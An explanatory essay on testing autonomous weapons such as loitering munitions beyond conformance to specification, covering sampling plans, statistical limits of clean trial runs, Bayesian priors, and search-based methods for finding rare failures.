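# Testing autonomous weapons beyond conformance to specification

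## What weapon acceptance testing proves and what autonomy changes

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that sets American policy on these weapons, calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose targets and attack them with no further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override. A missile that an operator fires at a particular tank is semi-autonomous even if it homes in by itself, because the operator selected the target. A munition that patrols an area and dives on the first vehicle that matches a stored list of types is autonomous, because under the directive a type of vehicle is too broad to count as a target that an operator has selected.

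Acceptance tests help a buyer decide whether to accept a delivered weapon under the contract. The methods were developed for shells, fuzes and missiles, which factories make in thousands and whose success or failure is usually obvious. An autonomous weapon can pass all these tests and still attack the wrong target in a situation the contract doesn't cover. How to test for that, and how people outside the programme could check that the testing was done, are open problems in weapons engineering and arms control. Solving either requires understanding what the existing tests prove.

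### How a buyer accepts an ordinary weapon

The process starts with a requirement, a military service's statement of what it needs, for example a way to stop armoured vehicles beyond the reach of its guns. Engineers turn the requirement into a specification, a list of measurable figures such as range, weight and operating temperatures. The contract binds the maker to those figures and lists the tests. The maker checks parts and assemblies in the factory, groups the finished items into lots and presents each lot for acceptance.

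Conformance testing checks whether a product meets its specification, and a maker whose product fails loses time and money. *Q617 Lot Acceptance Test* (2020), a supplier clause from the munitions maker General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems (GD-OTS), requires suppliers to give notice of any failure within three working days of the test and to deliver a report on it within 21 days of the failure. If the failure disqualifies the whole lot, the supplier must also provide a corrective action plan and may not submit items from that lot for acceptance.

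The weapon and all the numbers in this example of sampling are invented. The weapon is a loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, looks for armoured vehicles and dives on one when it finds it. The maker presents a lot of 1,000, and the specification requires the fuze to detonate on impact. Testing a fuze destroys it, so the buyer can test only a sample. ASTM, a standards body, leaves the sampling plan for destructive tests to the contract or the product specification.

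A simple plan consists of two numbers, as NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains: the sample size *n*, and the number *c* of defective items that the buyer will tolerate in the sample. Let the contract set *n* at 80 and *c* at 1. The buyer draws 80 fuzes at random, fires them, and accepts the lot if no more than one fails. If the production line turns out a share *p* of defective fuzes, the lot passes with probability

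(1 − *p*)^80 + 80*p*(1 − *p*)^79

The first term is the chance of drawing no defective fuze, and the other is the chance of drawing exactly one.

| True share of defective fuzes | Chance that the lot passes |
|---|---|
| 0.65% | 90% |
| 2% | 52% |
| 4.8% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.2% |

The maker and the buyer use this table to limit different risks. In NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the maker wants a high chance of acceptance at the "acceptable quality level", the defect rate both sides have agreed to tolerate. The buyer names a much higher defect rate and wants lots that bad to pass very rarely. If the agreed level here is 0.65 percent, the maker runs a risk of about 10 percent that a satisfactory lot fails. The buyer runs the same risk of accepting a lot in which 4.8 percent of the fuzes are duds, or about 48 munitions in the thousand.

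Tightening the rule moves risk from the buyer to the supplier. Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, the successor to the older military sampling tables, a single nonconforming item is enough to withhold acceptance. With the same sample of 80 fuzes, a zero-defect rule would lower the defect rate at which a lot still has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance from 4.8 to about 2.8 percent, but it would also reject about 41 percent of lots at the agreed defect level. Only a larger sample reduces both risks, and each extra fuze tested is one fewer for use.

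Passing the test justifies inferring that the 920 unfired fuzes resemble the 80 that were fired. That inference depends on how the lot was made and how the sample was drawn. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963) requires each lot, as far as practicable, to consist of one type of item, made under essentially the same conditions at essentially the same time. It also requires the inspector to draw the sample at random, without regard to quality.

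Real programmes have broken the second condition. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Tube-Launched, Optically-Tracked Wire-Guided Missile System* (1990) found that Hughes Aircraft, which made the TOW anti-tank missile, had not selected its acceptance samples at random, so the Army could have accepted missiles less reliable than the results indicated. By then the Army had bought about 250,000 TOW missiles. The auditors showed that the test results no longer supported the conclusion that the missiles were good, though they did not show that the missiles were worse.

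Results from a lot acceptance test also apply to untested items only under conditions similar to those of the test, even if the weapon has no software that makes choices. After the 1991 Gulf War, Congress's audit office, GAO, examined how many submunitions in American shells and rockets had failed to explode. Its report *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) found that the rockets with a 23 percent dud rate in lot acceptance tests were at −25°F (about −32°C) when testers fired them, and that the Army had not repeated the test at desert temperatures. GAO used the acceptance figures as the best measure available, but warned that combat rates might differ.

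### What military testing covers beyond the specification

Weapon testing involves more than the lot test. Engineers distinguish verification, checking that the maker built a system as specified, from validation, checking that the system does what its users need in the conditions of use. The invented fuze could pass verification by detonating on hard ground every time, yet fail validation because the enemy fights in a marsh. Armed forces also run two broad kinds of trial that go beyond checking the contract figures. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and measure performance. Operational testing has representative military users operate the weapon in realistic conditions, to judge whether it works in combat.

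These trials can show that a weapon is not ready for production. The US Army's SADARM of the early 1990s, whose submunitions could each sense and defeat a target, distantly resembles the invented munition. GAO's *Sense and Destroy Armor* judged the 155 mm version unready for even low-rate production because developmental testing had not demonstrated the reliability the Army required. In 1996 GAO recommended that the Pentagon test new sensors in conditions at least as stressful as those that had hampered American sensors in the Gulf War. The 2023 directive on autonomy requires realistic developmental and operational testing against opponents who adapt.

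Military testers knew long before autonomy that a weapon can meet its specification and still disappoint its users. Conformance testing alone falls well short of what an autonomous weapon needs, but it is harder to say how far the wider trials close the gap. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the Pentagon optimised its test methods for static hardware designs and that continuous software updates are straining those methods. Their complaint is mostly about speed, but autonomy adds a difficulty that would remain even if testers had all the time they wanted.

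### What changes when the weapon selects the target

The munition in the fuze example also has a camera, and the specification requires it to recognise at least 95 percent of the vehicles on its list from 2 kilometres away. Testers park listed vehicles on a test range, fly the munition past them many times and count how often it recognises them. It recognises 97 percent, so the buyer accepts it.

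The 95 percent figure covers only vehicles on the list. A program that labelled every object in view as a tank would score 100 percent. A competent buyer would notice this and add a limit on false recognitions, but to measure those, the testers need a set of things that are not targets. Tractors, ambulances, cranes, burnt-out hulks and a school bus under a tarpaulin all belong in that set, and no one could list everything else that does. The specification will therefore always have omissions, and more careful drafting can narrow this specification gap but not close it.

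The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) defines a defect as any nonconformance with specified requirements. By that definition, a munition that attacks an ambulance has no defect if no requirement covers ambulances. The autonomy directive defines failure more broadly, including failures caused by decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. It also links failure to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. A buyer who wants to test for unintended engagements is therefore looking for something that the older acceptance terms do not cover.

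The inputs are open-ended too. A fuze responds to a few physical quantities, but a camera's picture depends on light, haze, season, background, viewing angle, camouflage, damage to the vehicle and whatever is beside it. With three factors at three levels each, testers can cover all 27 combinations. Ten factors at three levels make 59,049. When there are too many combinations to test, testers normally use a method called design of experiments, in which they test a well-spread set of conditions and assume that behaviour changes smoothly between them. *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019), a briefing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, argues that this method is not enough on its own for an autonomous system, because testers do not know what all the factors are and cannot assume smooth behaviour between the points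 they tested.

Much of the roughness comes from learned components. In ordinary software, an engineer writes particular lines of code to meet a particular requirement, and a reviewer can trace one to the other. An image classifier gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the program's outputs match the labels on a collection of example pictures. No weight or group of weights corresponds to "do not attack ambulances", so the reviewer has nothing to trace. This problem has been known for at least a decade. In Defense One's *The Air Force Doesn’t Know How to Test Its Future Robotic Wingmen*, Major General Robert McMurry, then head of the Air Force Research Laboratory, described the normal practice of breaking system requirements down to the smallest subsystem and added, "I don't know how to do that in an autonomous system."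 Three years later, Tate still listed writing testable requirements for autonomy among the immediate research priorities.

A test also needs a test oracle, a rule or person that determines what the correct behaviour was. This is trivial for the fuze, which is correct if it detonates, and still easy for recognition on a range, because the testers parked the vehicles and know what they are. But recognition is only part of the decision to attack. The munition might find a listed vehicle with its hatches open and the crew walking away with raised hands, or one parked against the wall of an occupied house. Two experienced officers shown the same footage may disagree about the correct decision, and each may want information that is not in the footage. Where no agreed answer exists, the testers can record what the munition did but cannot score it. If they leave such cases out and report only the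 clear ones, the pass rate measures performance on an easier job than the one the weapon will have.

Finally, software undermines the usual inference from a sample to its lot, because every munition in the lot carries the same program. Manufacturing faults are scattered, so if 1 percent of the fuzes in a lot of 1,000 munitions are bad, about ten munitions will fail, in different places and on different days. But if the program mistakes a certain kind of lorry for a tank in certain light, every munition is liable to make the same mistake in those conditions, and a salvo of twenty may make it together. Schmidt et al. similarly worry that the effects of one faulty line of code can spread through a joint force.

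For the same reason, flying 80 munitions past one parked tank on one afternoon gives close to a single observation of the program, repeated 80 times. Sensor noise and small differences between cameras add a little variety. Lot sampling shows that units resemble one another, but the buyer already knows that copies of the same program are alike. The buyer needs to know whether untested situations resemble tested ones. A sampling plan with any number of trials could show this only if testers could draw situations at random from the war in which the weapon will be used, and nobody has a list of those situations.

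### Three failures behind a passing score

The munition that scored 97 percent could go wrong in at least three ways without departing from a single figure in its specification.

One problem is a combination of conditions that nobody tested. The testers tried low sun, wet ground and partly hidden vehicles separately, and the munition did well each time. In service it meets all three at once, along with a civilian recovery truck whose lowered crane sticks out like a gun barrel, and it attacks the truck. This is an edge case, a rare condition or combination of conditions at or near the limit of the declared conditions of use (the operating envelope), in which behaviour may change. Even careful testers can miss an edge case because there are more combinations of conditions than test flights.

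An enemy can also cause the failure deliberately. He can build plywood tanks, put a stove in each to imitate a warm engine, and let the munitions attack them. Worse, he might place the decoys beside something he wants the attacker blamed for hitting. The munition still conforms to its specification because it recognises genuine vehicles at the same rate as before. An opponent who finds a weakness will exploit it as often as he can, whereas the frequency of rare weather doesn't depend on the weapon's weaknesses. A low failure rate in ordinary trials is therefore little assurance that failures will be rare against an enemy.

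The remaining failure is the hardest to see because nothing fails during the tests. Suppose most of the training pictures came from military ranges, where tracked vehicles churn up the earth, and the classifier came to rely on the churned earth. The testers use the same kind of range, so the munition recognises the tanks, but over farmland, where the earth is also churned, it attacks tractors. Such a test misses what Tate calls "the right behavior for the right reasons". He argues that the reasons matter because they carry over to situations that nobody will test explicitly.

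His civilian example is PilotNet, a steering network built by the chip company Nvidia. Researchers analysed which parts of the camera picture influenced the network and found that it almost entirely ignored the road surface and responded to features that marked what was not road. That may be a good way to steer, but nobody could have learned it by watching where the car went, and a buyer would want to know it before sending the car somewhere with unfamiliar verges.

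### Is the usual sequence of tests enough?

Developers and users normally gain assurance from successive diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests. The Institute for Defense Analyses argues against relying on this sequence for autonomous systems. Such a system's dependability rests on its decision processes, which include how it interprets sensor data, models its surroundings, weighs goals, chooses an action, observes the result and perhaps alters its own logic after fielding. Because the tests "cannot possibly" cover every decision context the system could face, the institute concludes that commanders need another basis for confidence in situations that differ significantly from the tested ones.

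As it stands, the argument would apply to any weapon, since no test programme covers every context. Armies accept fuzes without firing them at every temperature between −30 and +50 degrees because physics and long experience with similar fuzes give them a well-founded belief about the temperatures in between. The argument therefore needs the further premise that no comparable belief is available for autonomous systems, and Tate's points about unknown factors and uneven behaviour provide it. With that premise, it follows only that the usual tests are insufficient. They remain necessary, and Tate himself says that the old tools are not useless.

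However, the premise does not hold for every weapon that meets the definition of autonomy. Tate attributes the problem to particular features: an enormous range of possible states, uneven responses, lack of transparency, behaviour that changes over time and behaviour that emerges from interaction. He writes that autonomous systems without these features pose no new assurance problem. Consider a ship's defensive gun that fires at anything approaching faster than a set speed within a set distance, in waters that the crew has declared closed. It selects and engages targets by itself, but its rule is short and depends on a few quantities that radar measures. Testers can vary speed, distance, angle and size step by step, much as they would for a fuze. They would still want to test odd cases, such as a friendly aircraft in trouble, but they could use the rule to work out in advance which ones matter.

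Tate also warns against judging how hard a weapon is to test by its degree of autonomy. In his view, real-time teamwork between people and machines can require a more sophisticated case than full autonomy does, because the person's reactions are another variable. He offers no data for this claim, but it is a useful check on the idea that keeping an operator involved must make a weapon easier to test.

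The reply applies only in part to the loitering munition. Established tests can cover its fuze, airframe, battery and the limits on where it may fly with little change, but they can't cover its classifier in the same way. A narrow operating envelope would help a good deal. If the commander may release the munition only over a stretch of open desert without civilian traffic, in daylight, for one hour, against one type of vehicle, the classifier no longer has to deal with most of the tractors, ambulances and wet farmland, and ordinary trials could cover much of what remains. Plywood tanks would still be a problem, because the enemy can carry them into the desert. The buyer would also be relying on a commander under pressure to keep the munition inside the envelope, which no test of the munition can check.

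## How much a run of successful trials can prove

Suppose the buyer accepts a narrow operating envelope and tests the loitering munition inside it, releasing 30 with live warheads, one at a time, over ground where listed armoured vehicles stand among lorries, tractors and wrecks. A trial fails if the munition dives on anything other than a listed vehicle. If all 30 trials succeed, how often might the munition still attack the wrong thing?

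### The bound for a clean run

Let *p* be the unknown probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent and *p* is the same in each, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the bound is roughly 3/*n*. For 30 clean firings it is 9.5 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but these firings can't rule out a munition that attacks the wrong thing almost once in ten flights. To find how many clean trials a stricter claim needs, the testers solve for *n* instead:

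*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

Showing a rate below 1 percent takes 299 clean trials, and showing one below 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

If one trial fails, the chance of seeing no more than one failure, (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), must fall to 5 percent. The same two terms gave the fuze lot's chance of passing. One failure in 30 firings raises the bound from 9.5 to 14.9 percent, and the longer programmes need over 50 percent more trials.

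| Failures seen | Trials needed to show less than 1% | Trials needed to show less than 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The testers have to fix the number of trials and the number of failures allowed before they start. If they plan 299 trials, see one failure and then extend the programme to 473, they have given the munition two chances to pass. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 percent would then pass about 7.6 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent.

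As with the fuzes, a rule that allows no failures also rejects good products. A munition that fails in 0.5 percent of flights, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure.

### What earlier studies found

Software engineers worked through this arithmetic in the 1990s for aircraft and other systems whose failure can kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system required to have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Assuming a constant failure rate, they calculated that a single copy under test would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would still take an average of about 114 years.

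The two NASA researchers also asked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to the failure rates of six experimental programs. Finding the last bug that needed fixing would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result by a different argument. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run without failure for a time *t*. The observer should then give it only an even chance of running for another *t* without failing. To give it even that chance of a billion hours of safe operation, the observer must first watch it run safely for a billion hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international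 safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The best-known application is to driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles. Reported injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show, at the same confidence, that the cars' injury rate was no higher than the human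 rate.

Kalra and Paddock also estimated that measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take their 100 cars about 400 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2025) objected to the size of the fleet and calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but a developer normally has a fleet that large only after selling the cars, and a munition would get comparable use only in a long war.

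But a munition doesn't need to be as reliable as an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because armed forces weigh safety against the danger from the enemy. If the buyer accepts a failure rate below 1 percent, the 299 flights needed are affordable, especially if testers remove the warhead, record the decision to dive and fly the same munition again.

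The buyer should still check whether the percentage is per object or per flight. If the munition examines 200 objects on each flight and wrongly attacks one object in 10,000, and the errors are independent, about 2 percent of flights would include a mistaken attack. That may be unacceptable even though the error rate per object looks tiny.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation holds if testers draw their trials from the conditions of use, the outcomes are independent and the system doesn't change. Strigini, in a message that Jones quotes, agrees that assumptions of constancy are normally wrong. He defends the calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic. This justifies rejecting a weapon with too few trials, but a weapon that has completed enough trials may still be less reliable than calculated if the assumptions are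 wrong.

A munition's overall failure rate depends on the conditions of use, because it is an average across situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose the munition fails in 0.2 percent of ordinary flights and in 60 percent of flights over plywood decoys, and that decoys appear in one test flight in 1,000. Its failure rate under test is about 0.26 percent, so it has a 46 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. An enemy who learns about the weakness may put decoys in the path of three flights in ten. The failure rate then rises to about 18 percent, although the munition has not changed. For the same reason, Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases must be statistically representative of operational use. They add that engineers have no way to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a prediction for another.

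The flights are not independent, because every munition runs the same program. At worst, 300 flights over ten arrangements of vehicles count as only ten trials, and the bound is about 26 percent instead of 1 percent. Real trials fall between these extremes, and the number of flights alone is not enough to determine where.

Correlation between errors also changes the risk that a given failure rate poses in battle. Take a salvo of 20 munitions, each with a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong thing. If their errors are independent, there is an 18 percent chance of at least one wrong attack and practically no chance of 20. If their errors are perfectly shared, there is a 1 percent chance that all 20 attack wrongly. The average number of wrong attacks is 0.2 per salvo in both cases, but a commander could reasonably accept the first risk and refuse the second. To show with 95 percent confidence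 that the chance of a mass failure is below 1 percent, testers would need 299 clean trials in independently drawn situations, however many munitions they flew in each.

Running more trials does not necessarily resolve doubts about whether their outcomes are independent. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates the lowest confidence that an assessor could justify in a failure rate below 1 percent after a run without failures, allowing for some probability that outcomes depend on one another. This confidence rose at first as successes accumulated, then fell, and eventually approached zero. A long run without failures may come from good software or from poor software in conditions that stayed easy, and in the worst case the second explanation becomes more likely as the run lengthens.

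The remaining assumption is that the weapon in service is the same as the one tested. A software update violates this assumption, even if it only repairs a fault that the trials exposed. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so testers cannot simply apply the earlier trial results to the updated weapon.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much more driving a driverless car needs after an update to support the same safety claim. In its example, the original version had driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which was enough, given a strong prior belief in its safety, to support a claim that it was as safe as a human driver. An assessor who was 99 percent confident that the updated version was no worse needed about 19 million more fatality-free miles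 to make the same claim. An assessor who was 80 percent confident needed about 170 million, more than the original version had needed. How much testing a weapon should repeat after an update is a question for the rules on approval and retesting.

### Adding what the buyer already believes

The bound uses only the trial results. In practice, the buyer also knows how the maker designed the munition, how its components performed and how similar weapons turned out. Bayesian methods combine such prior evidence with the trial results. They give the probability that the weapon is good, based on the prior belief and the clean run, whereas the classical bound gives how unlikely a clean run would be if the weapon were bad.

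The usual difficulty is that the calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify so much detail. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less. The assessor states a probability *θ* that the true failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal *ε*, and the method then takes the most pessimistic set of beliefs consistent with that statement. For a claim that the rate is below *p*, where *p* is higher than *ε*, the confidence after *n* clean trials is at least

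*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

In effect, the method compares a weapon that only just meets the goal with one that only just misses the claim, and each clean trial shifts belief slightly towards the better weapon. Suppose the munition's engineers aimed for a failure rate of 0.1 percent and the buyer wants 95 percent confidence in a rate below 1 percent. A buyer who was 90 percent sure the engineers had succeeded needs 83 clean trials, one who was 50 percent sure needs 326, and one who was 10 percent sure needs 569. For the cars, a 90 percent prior belief cut the 275 million miles to 69 million, and a 10 percent belief raised them to 476 million.

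So the saving depends on whether the buyer can justify the 90 percent. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest doing this with simple safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A program that keeps the munition inside a set area could be a similar subsystem, but it would not support a belief about which vehicles the munition attacks inside that area.

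A maker's good record is weaker evidence that its next weapon will be reliable than it looks. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a development method succeed in all *n* attempts should put the probability that the next attempt succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90 percent takes eight successes. If success means a failure rate of 0.1 percent, each of the eight earlier weapons would have needed thousands of trials to demonstrate that rate, and the new weapon would have to resemble them closely for their record to apply.

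Failures sharply increase the amount of testing this cautious approach requires. Zhao and colleagues found that, even with the 90 percent prior belief, a record with 43 deaths would need about 79 billion miles of driving to support one claim about cars, compared with about 5 billion under classical statistics.

Salako and Muhammad show that the type of failure matters as well. They studied a driverless car's monitor, which can err by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In one scenario, the monitor failed once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who kept the two kinds of error separate needed about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who recorded only that the monitor had failed. With less prior evidence about each kind of error, no number of successes was enough. Testers of the munition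 should therefore record attacks on tractors separately from failures to attack tanks, rather than combine them in a single pass rate.

### Sampling rare conditions more often

Testers can also spend their trials where failures are likely and correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of meeting situation *x* in use and *Q*(*x*) the probability with which the testers choose it. For *N* trials, with *f* equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimated failure rate is

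(1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*Q*(*x*ᵢ)

The ratio *P*/*Q* reduces the weight of situations that appear more often in the trials than in actual use. Suppose the combination of low sun, wet ground and a recovery truck with a lowered crane occurs on one flight in 1,000. Testers fly 200 trials and give half of them to this combination, so each of those trials has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The munition attacks the truck in 40 of these 100 trials and makes no mistakes in the other 100. The estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.002/200, or 0.04 percent. If the trials had followed the natural frequencies, the testers would have needed 2,500 flights on average to see this failure once.

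The method measures the contribution of the rare combination efficiently but adds little information about anything else. After the 100 ordinary flights without a failure, the failure rate in ordinary conditions could still be about 3 percent. Testers must also know which rare conditions to sample, which is a task for search methods, and how often those conditions occur. If the combination appears on one flight in 20 instead of one in 1,000, its true contribution is 2 percent, fifty times the estimate. Salako and Muhammad note that accelerated methods of this kind typically need validated models or detailed data. The buyer may have such data for weather, but the enemy sets *P*(*x*) for decoys and can change it after the tests.

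### Dividing the claim into parts

Suppose the buyer wants a failure rate below 0.01 percent, which would take 29,956 clean trials to show. The maker adds a checker, a second program that can veto each decision to attack. If the classifier errs in at most 1 percent of flights and the checker misses at most 1 percent of those errors, the combined failure rate is at most 0.01 percent. Two sets of 299 clean trials seem to be enough, but 95 percent confidence in each limit guarantees only 90 percent confidence in both.

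The calculation is valid only if the checker's 1 percent applies to the cases the classifier gets wrong. A checker that does well on ordinary scenes may do badly on those cases, because haze or an odd viewing angle can mislead both programs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written separately tend to fail together when some inputs are harder than others. Butler and Finelli describe a supporting experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

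Assuming that failures are independent can make a system look far safer than it is. In Butler and Finelli's example, three programs vote once a second for an hour, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any vote. If they fail independently, the chance of a system failure is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as about one in 100. To avoid relying on independence, the munition's testers would have to collect 299 separate cases that fool the classifier and show that the checker catches them all. A better classifier is fooled less often, so the cases would take longer to collect.

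Dividing the claim by situation, rather than by component, gives some protection against an enemy who changes how often each situation occurs. If testers show that the failure rate is below 1 percent in each of ten situations, it is below 1 percent in any mixture of them. For 95 percent confidence in all ten results, a simple correction requires 528 trials without a failure in each situation, or 5,280 altogether. The trials within each situation must still be independent and representative, and the result does not cover any situation the testers failed to list.

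## Searching for rare failures

Testers can treat edge-case testing as a search for dangerous situations that nobody has listed. They represent each scenario a loitering munition might meet as a point in a space, and a program searches that space for scenarios where the munition attacks the wrong thing. The search usually takes thousands of trials, so the program runs them in simulation, and the testers must then check whether the failures also happen outside the simulator.

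### How testers describe the space

A factor is anything in the scenario that can vary and might matter, such as the height of the sun, the wetness of the ground or the position of a truck's crane. Its levels are the values testers try, such as dry, damp, wet and flooded for the ground. Constraints exclude combinations that can't occur, such as hard shadows in thick fog.

The search space should extend a little beyond the operating envelope. Suppose the commander may release the munition only when the sun is at least 10 degrees above the horizon. A munition released in the evening with the sun at 12 degrees could still be circling half an hour later, when the sun is at 7 degrees. If it starts to attack tractors once the sun drops to 8 degrees, a search that stopped at 10 would miss a failure that can occur even when the commander follows the rules.

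### Covering every pair of conditions

Ten factors with four levels each give 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Combinatorial testing uses a short list of tests in which every pair of levels from any two factors appears at least once. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 pairs of levels, so the list must cover 720 pairs of levels. Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 of the 720.

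The list needs at least 16 tests, because any two four-level factors have 16 combinations. Sixteen would be enough only if no test repeated a pair, which is possible with up to five such factors but not with ten. In practice an algorithm builds the list one test at a time, adding whichever combination covers the most pairs not yet covered, and finishes with a few dozen tests.

The case for such a short list is that one or two conditions are enough to trigger most faults in ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues at NIST found this pattern in several kinds of program, and none of the failures they studied needed more than six conditions. The pattern is much less certain to hold for an image classifier, because a classifier combines thousands of small cues instead of following a few branches in a program.

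The munition attacks the recovery truck only when the sun is low, the ground is wet and the crane is lowered. Any three factors with four levels each have 64 combinations, so a list of 30 tests must miss at least 34 of them. Covering every three-factor combination takes at least 64 tests, and covering every four-factor combination takes at least 256. A list that includes the dangerous combination may include it only once. If the munition attacks the truck in 40 percent of flights under those conditions, it has a 60 percent chance of passing that test.

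"100 percent pairwise coverage" also covers only the factors on the list. Testers who never thought of the crane as a factor could report full coverage without ever lowering a crane during a test.

### Following a margin towards failure

Falsification uses the result of each trial to choose the next. The testers first write the requirement as a formula that gives a number instead of a pass or fail. Suppose the munition gives every object *i* in view a score *s*ᵢ(*t*) between 0 and 1 at each moment *t*, and dives when a score reaches 0.90. (The threshold is invented.) The requirement is that no object other than a listed vehicle ever reaches 0.90, and its margin is

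*ρ* = the smallest value of 0.90 − *s*ᵢ(*t*), over all moments *t* and all objects *i* that are not listed vehicles

If the highest score any tractor or truck receives during a flight is 0.35, the margin is 0.55. A margin of zero or less means the munition has dived on the wrong thing. Testers can build longer requirements from simple ones. The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, and that of "A or B" is the larger. The margin of "always A" is the smallest margin of A over time, and that of "eventually A" is the largest.

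An optimisation program then tries to make *ρ* as small as possible. It simulates some starting scenarios, computes their margins, changes the scenarios with the smallest margins, and repeats until a margin reaches zero or the budget runs out. If two flights both pass, but with margins of 0.55 and 0.05, the program searches next among scenarios similar to the second.

This works well when the margin shrinks gradually on the way to a failure. If the classifier scores every truck at about 0.2 until a particular reflection makes one jump to 0.95, the program can't tell which changes bring it closer to a failure and does little better than guessing. It can also settle in a region where the margin is small but never reaches zero, so testers restart it from many places. Requirements that combine different units cause another problem. If a requirement joins a distance in metres to a score between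 0 and 1, the score's margin will nearly always be smaller, and the search may ignore the distance unless testers rescale it.

Experiments with simulated race cars suggest that guiding the search can uncover many more failures. *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* describes a search that grows a tree of race situations, branching from those it has already reached. This search found several times more crashes than a random search. For some of the path planners tested, it found tens to hundreds of times more crashes in the second half of the track, which takes a longer sequence of events to reach.

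More recent work replaces the optimisation program with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, used it to find complicated manoeuvres by other vehicles that make an autonomous car fail. They compared it with existing methods on how quickly it found failures and how varied and useful those failures were. Variety matters because many failures may result from the same fault.

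### Finding the most likely path to a failure

A falsification program might report that the munition attacks a tractor when three rare sensor faults coincide with a sandstorm. That is a failure, but the buyer would rather learn about more likely ones. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

The method treats disturbances as moves in a game. At each step *t* of the simulation, the search program chooses a disturbance *a*ₜ, such as a gust or a burst of camera noise. A model gives the probability *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) of that disturbance when the simulation is in state *s*ₜ. The program looks for the sequence that gives

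the largest value of Σ log *p*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ), provided that the sequence ends in a failure

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For example, a single sensor fault with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is less likely than five ordinary gusts in a row with a probability of 1 in 5 each, or 1 in 3,125 together. If both sequences end with an attack on a tractor and are otherwise equally likely, the program ranks the gusts higher. To guide the search, the program also receives a penalty for each run that ends without a failure, and the penalty is smaller when the run came close to one.

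Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method in 2015 to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They defined a failure as a near-collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Their search found near-collisions in encounters with one other aircraft and with several. It did better than random simulation at finding near-collisions and at finding likely ones.

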